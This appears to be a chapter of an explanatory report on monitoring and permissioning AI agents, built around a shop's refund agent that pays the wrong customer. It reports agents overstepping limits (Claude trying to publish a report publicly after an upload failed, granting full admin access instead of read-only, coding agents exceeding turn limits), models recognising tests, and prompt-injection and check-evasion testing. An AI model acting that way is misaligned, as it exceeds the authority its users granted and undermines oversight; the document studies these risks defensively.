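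Developers can check whether models behave differently in tests by comparing their output in tests and in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes counting how often a language model called Beam mentions that it is in a test. The rate was similar in tests and in real use, except in tests that try to talk the model out of its rules. According to the report, a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low count can't rule out the problem.

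More realistic tests reduce one source of error, the model's awareness that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared traditional, handcrafted tests of GPT-5.2 with simulations of its deployment. On three measures of this awareness, the rates in the simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, much closer than the rates in the traditional tests. But a simulation can still leave out the cases that will cause trouble.

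The shop could also run the agent on real emails while staff continue to write the replies and pay the refunds. Customers would be answering the staff's messages, not the agent's, so the test would resemble deployment only up to the agent's first reply. A small pilot in which the agent answers some customers itself would show how they respond to it, but any wrong refunds would cost the shop money.

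## Monitoring agents

Once the refund agent is answering customers, the shop has to notice when it goes wrong. Operators of ordinary software watch how many requests fail, how long replies take (latency) and how heavy the load is. As *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes, they treat a web service as healthy if it returns the standard success code, 200.

For a model that labels customer emails, operators watch accuracy and input drift. Live emails arrive without correct labels, so staff have to label a sample to measure accuracy, but they can check for drift without labels by comparing this month's emails with last month's. Flehmig and colleagues consider drift more serious when it changes the right answers as well as the inputs. A good model may still label emails correctly if customers start writing in a chattier style, but not if the emails need a label it never learned. For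 a pipeline, operators also count completed stages and check the data passed between them, for example by looking for orders with no delivery date.

### A wrong refund without an error

Suppose a customer called Maria Lopez writes about a cracked kettle. Her husband ordered it, so the order is under his name and email address. Another customer called Maria Lopez recently bought the same kettle.

| Step | The agent's action | Result | Status |
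|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up orders under the sender's email address | No orders | Success |
| 2 | Searches for orders by "Maria Lopez" | One order, a $40 kettle delivered 12 days ago | Success |
| 3 | Emails the customer to ask if she means the $40 kettle | "Yes, that's the one" | Success |
| 4 | Checks that order for an earlier refund | None | Success |
| 5 | Refunds the order | $40 paid to the card on the order | Success |
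| 6 | Tells the customer that her money is on its way | Message sent | Success |

The refund goes to the wrong Maria Lopez at step 5. The shop finds out two weeks later, when the customer who was owed it writes to ask where it is.

None of the usual measures would have shown that the agent paid the refund to the wrong person. Every call succeeded and the replies were quick. The email looked like thousands of others, so a drift alarm had nothing to detect. All the steps finished, the order records were accurate, and the day's refund total was the same as if the agent had paid the right person.

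*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of agent mistakes. A medical scheduling agent cancels a patient's appointment before confirming a new one, then can't find a free slot. An expenses agent classes a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. The tools report success in both cases because the mistake is in the choice or order of the actions.

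The shop could add a check for this problem, such as counting refunds where the sender's address doesn't match the order and the customer gave no order number. This would catch the Lopez refund, but someone has to think of each check, and the agent's next mistake may be a different kind. To investigate that mistake, the shop needs a record of what the agent did and what information it had.

### What to record

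| Record | What the shop could learn from it about the Lopez refund |
|---|---|
| Goal and instructions | Whether the agent had a rule about confirming a customer's identity |
| Context at each step, including stored notes | That only a name and a type of kettle linked the customer to the order |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | That the search covered one name and found one order |
| Approvals | Whether a member of staff approved the payment, and what they saw |
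| Versions of the model and harness | Whether such mistakes began after an update |
| Changes in the environment | That $40 reached another customer's card |

Many logs contain only what the agent produced, which can make failures harder to diagnose. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could find the step that caused each of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. The model found the right step in 30% of cases when it had full traces, but in only 17% without the inputs to each step and the description of the system.

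Monitoring changes in the environment requires a source outside the agent, because a tool's "success" message is not independent evidence that the change happened. The shop can check the payment company's ledger. A coding agent's command may change files that don't appear in its output. *ExecWeave* (2026) describes an earlier system, AgentSight, that records effects in the operating system from outside the agent and matches them with the model's messages.

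### Trace formats

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names and formats for the data that software produces about its own operation. A trace consists of spans, and each span records one step with a start, an end and usually a parent span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extend this format to agents. A run of the refund agent would be an "invoke_agent" span, with a "chat" span for each model call and an "execute_tool" span for each tool call.

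An agent's span can include its version, a conversation identifier and the number of tokens it used (tokens are the pieces of text that models process). It can also include the model the harness requested and the model that responded, which is useful if a provider routes requests between models. Only the operation name and the provider are always required. The instructions and messages are "opt-in", so a developer has to turn them on. Without them, the shop could see that the agent emailed Maria Lopez at step 3 but not what it asked her.

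The format has no field for some of the information the shop needs. TinyFish, a company newsletter, points out that the conventions identify which software ran but not who authorised it or within what limits. *Towards an Agent Operating System* notes that spans don't record how old a stored memory was when the agent used it.

The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by late August. OpenTelemetry asks existing tools not to switch to newer versions by default, so two products may use different names for the same thing.

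Vendors have their own formats, and *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) compares several of them. LangSmith, LangChain's monitoring product, calls each unit of work a "run", groups up to 25,000 runs into a trace, and links the traces of a longer conversation with a thread identifier. Amazon's agent service uses sessions, traces and spans. The thread or session matters in the Lopez case because her reply the next day may start a new trace, which would put the agent's question and its refund in different traces.

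When several agents share the work, their records can also be stored in different places. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log. To follow one request, an engineer has to join the logs of every agent that received it. Passing a shared trace identifier from agent to agent would make this much easier.

### Finding the cause

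When a program fails, engineers can often trace the failure to one faulty call or exhausted resource. Foster observes that an agent's failure may instead come from a series of decisions that were each reasonable. For example, an agent handling a refund sensibly searched by name after an email lookup found nothing. The search returned only one Maria Lopez, so the agent had no reason to suspect there was another. It then asked the customer about the kettle, which was easier for her to answer than a request for an order number. After she said yes, the refund complied with the shop's policy.

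Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a definition that picks out one step anyway. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one, let the later steps adjust, and call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest counts as the cause. In the Lopez case, this is probably step 3. If the agent had asked for the order number, it would have found her husband's order.

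Chen and colleagues instead attribute a failure to the point where a later part of the system misses a mistake it was responsible for catching. Suppose a second model reviews every refund for the shop and approves this one. The cause is still the question at step 3 under the first definition, but it is the review under Chen and colleagues' rule. The shop would repair a different component in each case, so it should choose a rule before counting failures.

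Zhang and colleagues applied their definition to 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the mistake in each log by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step was close to zero.

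Newer methods do better on the same failures, mainly by tracing how information passed from step to step. *FALAT* (2026) searches a log by following the dependencies between steps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model map which later steps used which earlier results, then trace each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of films at step 12, another overlooks an entry at step 16, and the wrong total appears at step 19. DeFA correctly picks step 16 as the source of the error. Using GLM-5.2, it found the exact step in 52.7% of cases, compared with 17.9% when the same model simply read the whole log.

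Deng and colleagues also used 300 failures from a newer collection, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's makers inserted one error into each of thousands of successful runs, so they knew each failure's cause without having to judge it.

| Method | Failures | Right agent or component | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of Zhang and colleagues' three | Who&When, 184 real failures | 53.5% | 14.2% |
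| Chen and colleagues, full traces | Their own 220 real failures | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| *FALAT* | Who&When, hand-built system only | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, inserted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The 80.3% is a poor guide to accuracy on real failures. GLM-5.2 scored 69.7% on those 300 cases just by reading the log, so inserted errors seem much easier to find. One reason, according to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), is that inserted errors can often be identified from the wording of a single step. A simple word-based classifier that read each step's reasoning in isolation found the inserted error in every run of one system and 95% of runs of another. On another collection, a similar classifier found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of real ones. The best current estimate is that automated methods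 find the exact step in about half of real failures.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a finished log can't separate what caused an agent's failure from what merely happened alongside it. It recommends that researchers restore the agent and its environment to an earlier moment, change only the suspected cause, and run the agent again.

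Restoring that moment exactly is difficult because a saved copy can leave out information that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from each saved copy with a fixed procedure in place of a model. Copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the saved copies didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original.

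The shop could restore its order records to the moment before step 3, make the agent ask for an order number, and run the remaining steps several times. But it can't ask Maria Lopez to answer again, so it would have to simulate her reply.

Fixed rules may be enough to choose a repair. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a test of customer-support agents built by other AI systems, checks the possible causes of a failure in a set order. It first rules out faults in the test equipment, then asks whether the builder left out a relevant rule, and then whether the agent failed to get a decisive detail from the customer. For example, if a shop's agent was never given a rule for matching customers to orders, the fault lies in how it was built. If it had the rule, the fault is that it didn't ask the customer for a detail it needed.

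Automated attribution is more reliable across many failures than for any single failure. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified which agent in the hand-built system caused the most failures, although they were often wrong about individual cases. The shop could use such a method to find where its agent usually goes wrong. For decisions that change a repair or hold part of an organisation responsible, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a named person make the final attribution.

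### Limits that act before an action

Finding the cause of the Lopez refund doesn't recover the $40. Wang and colleagues tested how much earlier intervention helps. Their agent did tasks such as updating a customer's order, and every change left a permanent record. They planted faults in 72 of 96 runs. Without intervention, 25% of runs ended with the correct result and 50% avoided unsafe operations.

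Repairing failed runs afterwards raised the share of correct results to 99%, but the share of runs without unsafe operations stayed at 50% because the agent had already changed the wrong order. When a monitor interrupted the agent as soon as it detected a fault, the share of safe runs rose to 87.5%. The monitor caught every planted fault without a false alarm, which is unlikely in a real shop, so the gain there would probably be smaller.

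Spending is easier to control in advance because the harness can calculate it. Foster describes an agent that manages a company's cloud computers. It detects an anomaly, rents more machines and runs paid diagnostic tools, and its owner learns the cost only after the agent has exceeded the budget. If such an agent spent $5 a minute and the billing figures arrived hourly, it could spend $300 before anyone received an alert.

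Foster calls for limits that take effect before the money is gone. A harness could allow an action only if

*s* + *r* + *c* ≤ *B*

where *s* is the amount already spent, *r* is the amount reserved for actions in progress, *c* is the most the next action could cost, and *B* is the budget. The reserved amount matters when several runs happen at once. Suppose the shop allows $500 of refunds a day and has paid $440 when two runs each request $40. If the harness compares each request only with the amount spent, both pass and the shop pays $520. If the first request reserves its $40, the second would bring the total to $520, and the harness refuses it.

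The cost of a refund is known in advance, but the cost of a model call depends on how much the model writes. The harness can cap the length of the answer and assume the call will cost as much as the longest answer allowed. An agent that starts other agents is harder to budget for, unless each new agent receives a fixed share of the remaining budget.

A sudden stop can also do damage, for example if the agent has promised a refund and can no longer pay it. Foster suggests that an agent nearing its limit should simplify its work or ask for a higher limit. The shop's agent could keep enough in reserve to tell the customer about the delay and pass her case to staff.

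The Lopez refund would have fit within this budget on almost any day, but the limit would keep such mistakes to a total of $500 a day.

### Who can see what

Several organisations usually each hold part of the record of one case. When a shop uses an agent, for example, the model provider receives the text of each request, while the shop has the order records and the results of the agent's actions.

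Anthropic ran into this limit when it studied tool calls from its customers' agents. A request from the refund agent would contain the conversation so far, but Anthropic couldn't reliably link that request to later ones in the same session. It also couldn't tell whether the financial trades its model ordered took place, or whether a person later reviewed an agent's work in the customer's system. Anthropic can, however, follow a whole session in Claude Code, its own product.

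A model provider is therefore well placed to notice a pattern across thousands of customers, such as a new model that calls a tool incorrectly, but it couldn't discover that a payment went to the wrong Maria Lopez. The shop could discover this by comparing the trace with its order records, but if it rents its model, it can't examine what happened inside the model. Wang and colleagues point out that companies running an open model on their own computers can also record internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible next words.

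The people affected by an agent's actions see the least of what it did. The first Maria Lopez has only the agent's emails, and the second has an unexplained $40 on her card statement.

### Privacy and cost

A full trace of the case contains one customer's messages and another customer's order, which the first customer had no right to see. Anyone at the shop who can open the trace can read both. Collecting less text reduces this exposure but can also remove evidence.

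*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a compromise in which the record of each model call can hold a short preview of the prompt or a hash, a code computed from the text. Matching hashes show that two runs received the same prompt, but nobody can read the prompt from its hash. A preview might not help with the Lopez refund either, because each prompt would probably start with the shop's standard instructions.

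Deciding how long to keep the text involves a similar trade-off. Hyrax, a software vendor's blog, reports that Anthropic's compliance service gives organisations full transcripts of local sessions, including commands and file changes, and keeps them for six years by default. A shop that kept full transcripts that long would expose years of customers' messages if someone broke into its stored data. But if it deleted traces after a week, the Lopez trace would be gone before she complained. If it kept a random 1% of traces, it would have only a 1% chance of having hers.

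Saving only the text added at each step takes much less storage than saving every input in full, because each input repeats the conversation so far. If the first input is 5,000 tokens and each step adds 500, saving all the inputs of a 50-step run takes 862,500 tokens, while saving the first input and the additions takes 29,500. The shorter record is complete as long as the harness also logs any text it cuts or summarises.

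Analysing traces can cost more than storing them. Zhang and colleagues' step-by-step method used about 88,000 tokens per failure on the hand-built system's logs, five times as many as reading the whole log at once. Few teams would want to use this method on every run.

The shop could keep the order number, amount, approvals and software versions for every run of the refund agent, and automatically check each payment against the order records. It could store the messages separately, let only a few staff open them, and delete them after 90 days unless a customer has disputed the refund.

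## Permissions and authority

The agent could pay the wrong Maria Lopez because it had permission to refund any customer's recent order. A permission is a rule, enforced by software, that lets a system read or change something. Models, programs and agents differ in how much permission they need and whether anyone can work this out beforehand.

The model that labels emails needs no permissions, because the software that calls it opens the inbox and stores the result.

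The refund program needs exactly the permissions its code uses. An engineer can read the code and list them: look up an order's date and price, pay up to $100 to the card on the order, send a standard email, and add a case to the staff queue. If the engineer forgets one, the program fails at the same point every time until someone adds it. Engineers grant many programs broader permissions to save work, but they can always list the ones a program needs. They can also do this for each step of the pipeline, where the labelling step never needs access to payments.

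Nobody can write a complete list for the agent, because the model chooses its actions during the run. One cracked kettle requires a search by name, and the next may require the delivery company's records. Suppose *P* is the set of permissions the shop grants beforehand and *N*(τ) is the set that a run τ turns out to need. The agent can complete the run only if

*N*(τ) ⊆ *P*

Any other permission in *P* is unnecessary in that run, but a mistaken call could still use it. If 400 of 1,000 requests end in a refund, the other 600 don't need the permission to pay. Reducing *P* limits the mistaken calls an agent can make but causes more runs to fail.

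In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask readers how to limit an agent's permissions when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

### Ability and authority

What an agent is able to do and what it has the authority to do can come apart in both directions.

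| | Within the agent's authority | Outside the agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Able | Refunding a kettle to the customer who bought it | Refunding another customer's kettle |
| Unable | Refunding a kettle while the payment system is down | Refunding $300 when the tool stops at $50 |

The Lopez refund belongs in the top right cell. The shop gave the agent authority through an instruction, roughly "refund customers for their own damaged goods", and ability through a refund tool with a limit. The tool could check the amount but not whether the order belonged to the person writing, so the payment exceeded the agent's authority without breaking any technical rule.

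Agents are more likely than programs to reach this cell because they look for another route when the first one fails. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it. A program would have reported an error when the upload failed, unless someone had written the fallback in advance.

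An agent can exceed limits stated in its instructions, as some coding agents did when they ran past the 30-turn limit in their prompts.

### Least privilege

Security engineers try to give each part of a system only the permissions its task requires, a principle called least privilege. For the refund agent, the shop would first remove tools that aren't needed for refunds, such as one that changes prices. It would then limit what the remaining tools can do. The agent would search orders with a tool that returns the item, date and order number but no address or card details, rather than one that can run any query on the order database. The refund tool would accept an order number and refund only the card used for that order, so the agent couldn't send money to a new account. It would also reject refunds of more than $50 or more than the customer paid.

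Permissions can also change during a run. The agent could start with the search tool alone and gain the refund tool only after ordinary code has matched the customer to an order.

Each restriction also prevents the agent from doing some useful work. Limiting its search to orders under the sender's own address would have prevented the payment to the wrong Maria Lopez, but would also have kept it from finding the first customer's kettle order. Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 monthly requests come from an address that doesn't match the order, and each takes a member of staff six minutes. The stricter rule then adds five hours of staff work a month, which the shop can compare with what it loses to wrong refunds.

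An agent that sets up access for other people or systems can violate least privilege by granting them more than they need. In another case from Anthropic, someone asked Claude to provide read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The automated check caught the mismatch.

### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits how much authority an agent has. A separate problem arises when a system has authority from two sources and uses the wrong one. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the standard account of this problem. It tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

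Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write files there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

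The customer had no right to overwrite that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. The compiler was acting for two parties and had no way to indicate whose authority it was using. The same thing happened with the Lopez refund, although that customer was honest and had only answered a vague question.

| | Compiler | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Its own authority | Write files in its home directory | Refund any recent order |
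| What the requester supplied | A file name | A name and a type of kettle |
| What the software checked | The compiler's right to write the file | The agent's right to refund the order |
| What nobody checked | The customer's right to write the file | The customer's claim to the order |
| Result | Lost billing records | $40 on another customer's card |

Hardy explains why the obvious fixes fail. The compiler can't block all writes to its home directory, because some customers may have a legitimate reason to write there. Blocking writes to the billing file isn't enough, because other files are also sensitive and the engineers may add more. Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. This worked for the billing file, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities.

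Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file. A customer would hand over another for the debugging output, and nobody could hand over a capability they didn't have. The compiler would no longer use file names, so it couldn't apply its own authority to a name someone else had supplied.

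The shop could copy this design. When a customer follows a link sent to the address on the order, the shop's software would create a code that stands for one order and permits one refund. The refund tool would accept only such codes. If *A* is the set of orders the agent may refund and *C* is the set the customer may claim, the tool would then pay only for orders in

*A* ∩ *C*

If a shop has 10,000 recent orders and the customer placed three of them, this means one run puts only those three at risk instead of all 10,000. The first customer's husband would have to open the link, because the order was under his address. In the Lopez case, the link would have gone to the other Maria Lopez. She could still have accepted money she wasn't owed, but the agent couldn't have paid her by itself.

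The fix has to be made outside the model. Tymshare's compiler wrote two known kinds of file, so its programmers could specify which authority applied to each. But the refund agent's model may request a refund at any point in a run, and the request looks the same whoever the agent is acting for. The harness therefore has to attach the customer's identity to the run and check it on every call.

### Instructions and data

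When a customer types an order number into the refund program's web form, the code treats the entry as an order number. The code determines what happens next, whatever the customer types. Programming errors sometimes break this separation between code and input, but engineers have reliable ways to restore it.

An agent doesn't have the same separation. The shop's instructions, the customer's email and the results of tool calls all enter the model's context as text, and the same parameters process all of it. The harness can label each piece with its source, and developers can train a model to give the shop's instructions priority. But the label is also just text in the context, so its effect depends on how well the training worked.

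Making the agent ignore outside text wouldn't help, because it has to respond to that text to do its job. If a customer emails that she would prefer a new kettle to a refund, that should change what the agent does, but a statement in her email that the returns period is now a year should not. The two statements differ in meaning and in whether the customer has the right to decide the matter, and file permissions can't express that difference.

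Access rights alone can't determine whose wishes an agent carries out. They may allow it to issue a $40 refund, but the payment system receives the same call whether the shop's policy or a stranger's text led to it. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone places text where an agent will read it in order to redirect the agent.

Defences have improved. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents against 72 hidden scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 when an automated check screened the agent's inputs and actions. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with a similar check, and 19.03% succeeded with full access and no check. The testers used their own browser connection, which lacked safeguards that the two companies build into theirs. OpenAI also released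 a new version of its check shortly before Anthropic published the results.

A perfect score on 720 attempts also leaves open the possibility that some attacks would succeed. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate of similar attacks would probably be below about 0.4%. But the ten attempts at each scenario have much in common, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that bound to about 4%. Attackers can also invent new approaches after seeing a defence.

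It is safest to assume that outside text will sometimes redirect an agent, so its permissions should limit what it can do when that happens. If the refund agent can reach only the orders of the customer it is answering, a misleading email can't affect other customers' orders. Booth and colleagues also propose tracking where prompts and data came from and using that information in access decisions. For example, once a coding agent has read a public web page, the harness could stop it from sending files outside the company for the rest of the run.

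### Ways to grant authority

Developers have several ways to give an agent permissions and to check how it uses them, and most products combine more than one.

| Arrangement | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing the user's login | Works on sites that never planned for agents | The agent can do everything the user can |
| An identity for the agent | Separate records, and a way to switch off the agent alone | Doesn't show whom the agent is acting for |
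| Limited, expiring delegation | Named actions, for a named person, until a set time | Someone has to choose the limits in advance |
| Approval of each action | A person sees each call before it happens | People stop reading |
| Approval of a plan | A person can reject the whole approach | The agent may have to depart from the plan |
| Automated checks | Every call gets the same scrutiny | Misses some harmful calls and blocks some safe ones |

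The easiest way to give an agent access to an account is to share a login. A customer who lets a personal agent use her shop account to check a delivery also lets it change her address and place orders. The shop's records show only that she logged in. To remove the agent's access, she may have to change her password or end every open session.

If the agent has its own identity, its actions are recorded under its own name, and the shop can suspend it without locking out any person. A separate identity doesn't prevent the confused deputy problem, because one account that serves thousands of customers has broad authority and may not indicate which customer it is serving. Booth and colleagues therefore want to link each agent to the identity of the user it acts for, which would also help show who is accountable for an action.

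Delegation can make this link with a token, a piece of data that software presents as proof of permission. A token for the refund agent might allow it to refund order 1182 for Maria Lopez, up to $40, until six o'clock tomorrow. A thief could use this token to make at most one $40 refund to the card on the order. A stolen token that allowed $500 of refunds a day for 30 days could cost the shop $15,000. But if the customer took two days to answer, the narrow token would expire, and the harness would have to get a new one before the agent could continue.

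Tokens matter more when one agent passes work to another. The second agent should receive at most part of the first one's authority. If the refund agent asks a second agent to find a delivery record, it should pass on permission to read that record but not its permission to pay.

Much of the technology already exists. Many websites use the OAuth 2.0 standard to let one app access part of a person's account in another. Booth and colleagues propose applying OAuth and other existing standards to agents. One of these is the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, which itself relies on OAuth. Their paper describes a possible NIST project that would produce a practice guide with working examples. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November conference session.

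The standards can carry a limit from one system to another, but they can't determine what the limit should be. For example, an OAuth token can specify that an agent may refund $40, but someone still has to decide that $40 is the right amount, either before the run or during it.

### Approving actions and plans

If the shop can't set every limit in advance, it can have a person approve decisions as the agent works. Approval helps only when that person notices something the agent missed. An employee who saw "refund $40 to Maria Lopez for a damaged kettle" would probably have approved it, because the request doesn't show the mistake. Someone reviewing the plan "search by name, ask the customer about the item, pay" might have noticed that no step confirmed the order was hers.

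Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. It suggests that many people approve single actions by reflex. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it. Most of the actions were probably safe, and a user may reject a harmless plan because they want the work done differently.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had avoided some permission requests by writing a rule that approved certain commands in advance. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

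An experiment gives better evidence that people miss dangerous requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

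The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated check, in which a model reviews each tool call before the harness runs it, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands both, only one, or neither stopped.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 |
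| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the tester and the check to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed the same.

With this many testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two points in either direction. It is harder to tell how far the figure applies outside the experiment. The testers had no code of their own to lose and weren't responsible for a working product, so they may have paid less attention than an engineer whose company's database was at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The experiment is good evidence that people who approve a long series of requests can overlook an obvious danger, and that the rate falls with repetition,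 but it is poor evidence of the exact rate among engineers at work.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and the check lets the agent run longer without interruption. The published counts make the comparison easier to examine, but the report doesn't give the check's false-alarm rate, the share of safe commands it blocks. Without that rate, readers can't judge how useful the check is, because one that blocked every command would also have caught all 1,053.

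False alarms matter because dangerous commands are rare in ordinary work. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the check blocks 89% of dangerous commands and 1% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 commands, it would block 89 dangerous ones and 999 safe ones, so about 92% of its blocks would be mistakes. This may be tolerable if the agent can find another way to do the task. But if the agent has to ask its user each time, most of the questions will be about safe commands, and people learn to approve such requests without reading them.

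Results from real use show the same pattern as the experiment. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which people approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Another limitation is that a model judged the harm.

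The safety company Apollo Research helped reduce the check's miss rate from 12% to 7% in a separate test with attacks designed to get past it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The shop could similarly have an automated check review every tool call and ask staff to approve only the few refunds above $50, since people are more likely to read requests when they see three a day than when they see 300.

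Many organisations have loosened approval requirements for AI without keeping equally good records of what it does. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 70% said they let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. If the other 51% lack complete records, at least 21% of respondents must have loosened approval without having such records. The answers are self-reported, and the 70% could include organisations that let AI do one harmless task without approval as well as those that let it make payments.

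About a quarter of the survey's respondents chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls on AI, fewer than chose any other option. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organisations find it hard to say what a new agent should be allowed to do. They plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Waiting makes the problem of the incomplete list worse, because people come to rely on whatever the agent has been doing.

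### The user's permission and the site's

The shop controls both its agent and its order database. A personal agent usually works on sites that belong to someone else, so it may need permission from both its user and the site's owner. A legal dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, shows how these permissions can conflict.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant, which can shop in a user's Amazon account. In October 2025, Amazon wrote to Perplexity and accused it of intentionally evading Amazon's efforts to identify the agent and putting customers' data at risk (Amazon, 2025). According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity argued that an agent inherits its user's permissions.

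Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal act prohibits, among other things, intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. In March 2026, a district court found that Amazon would probably win, because Amazon hadn't authorised the access and customers' permission couldn't replace Amazon's. The court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

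The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on August 4 because of how the agent works. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers return instructions for the next step, and the user's computer carries them out on Amazon's site. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's, so the court held that the user had accessed Amazon with the help of a tool.

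McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges limited their ruling to the two anti-hacking laws and the facts before them. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

The ruling established who was probably accessing the computer. It left open whether Amazon's contract with the user allowed her to send an agent, so it doesn't establish that an agent inherits all its user's permissions. Similarly, a concert-goer can give her ticket to a friend, but the venue may have sold it on the condition that only she can use it.

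The ruling may not cover other agents. Cooley points out that the result could differ if an agent had more autonomy or if its maker's servers communicated directly with the site. OpenAI's dots run on their own cloud computers, so their requests may reach a shop without passing through the user's machine. The legal result might then be different even if the customer gave the same instruction.

FindLaw reports that on August 18 Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the lower court, as Constantin (2026) reported on September 21 in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. In the complaint, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

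Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, that month. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use those details without seeing them. Even if Meta is right, that addresses only the concern about login details, and Amazon still hasn't agreed to let Muse use its site.

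In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that a site needs to be able to turn away hostile traffic. But if every site can set binding conditions on how people visit it, ordinary users may break rules they have never read. Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep out agents that bypass its product recommendations.

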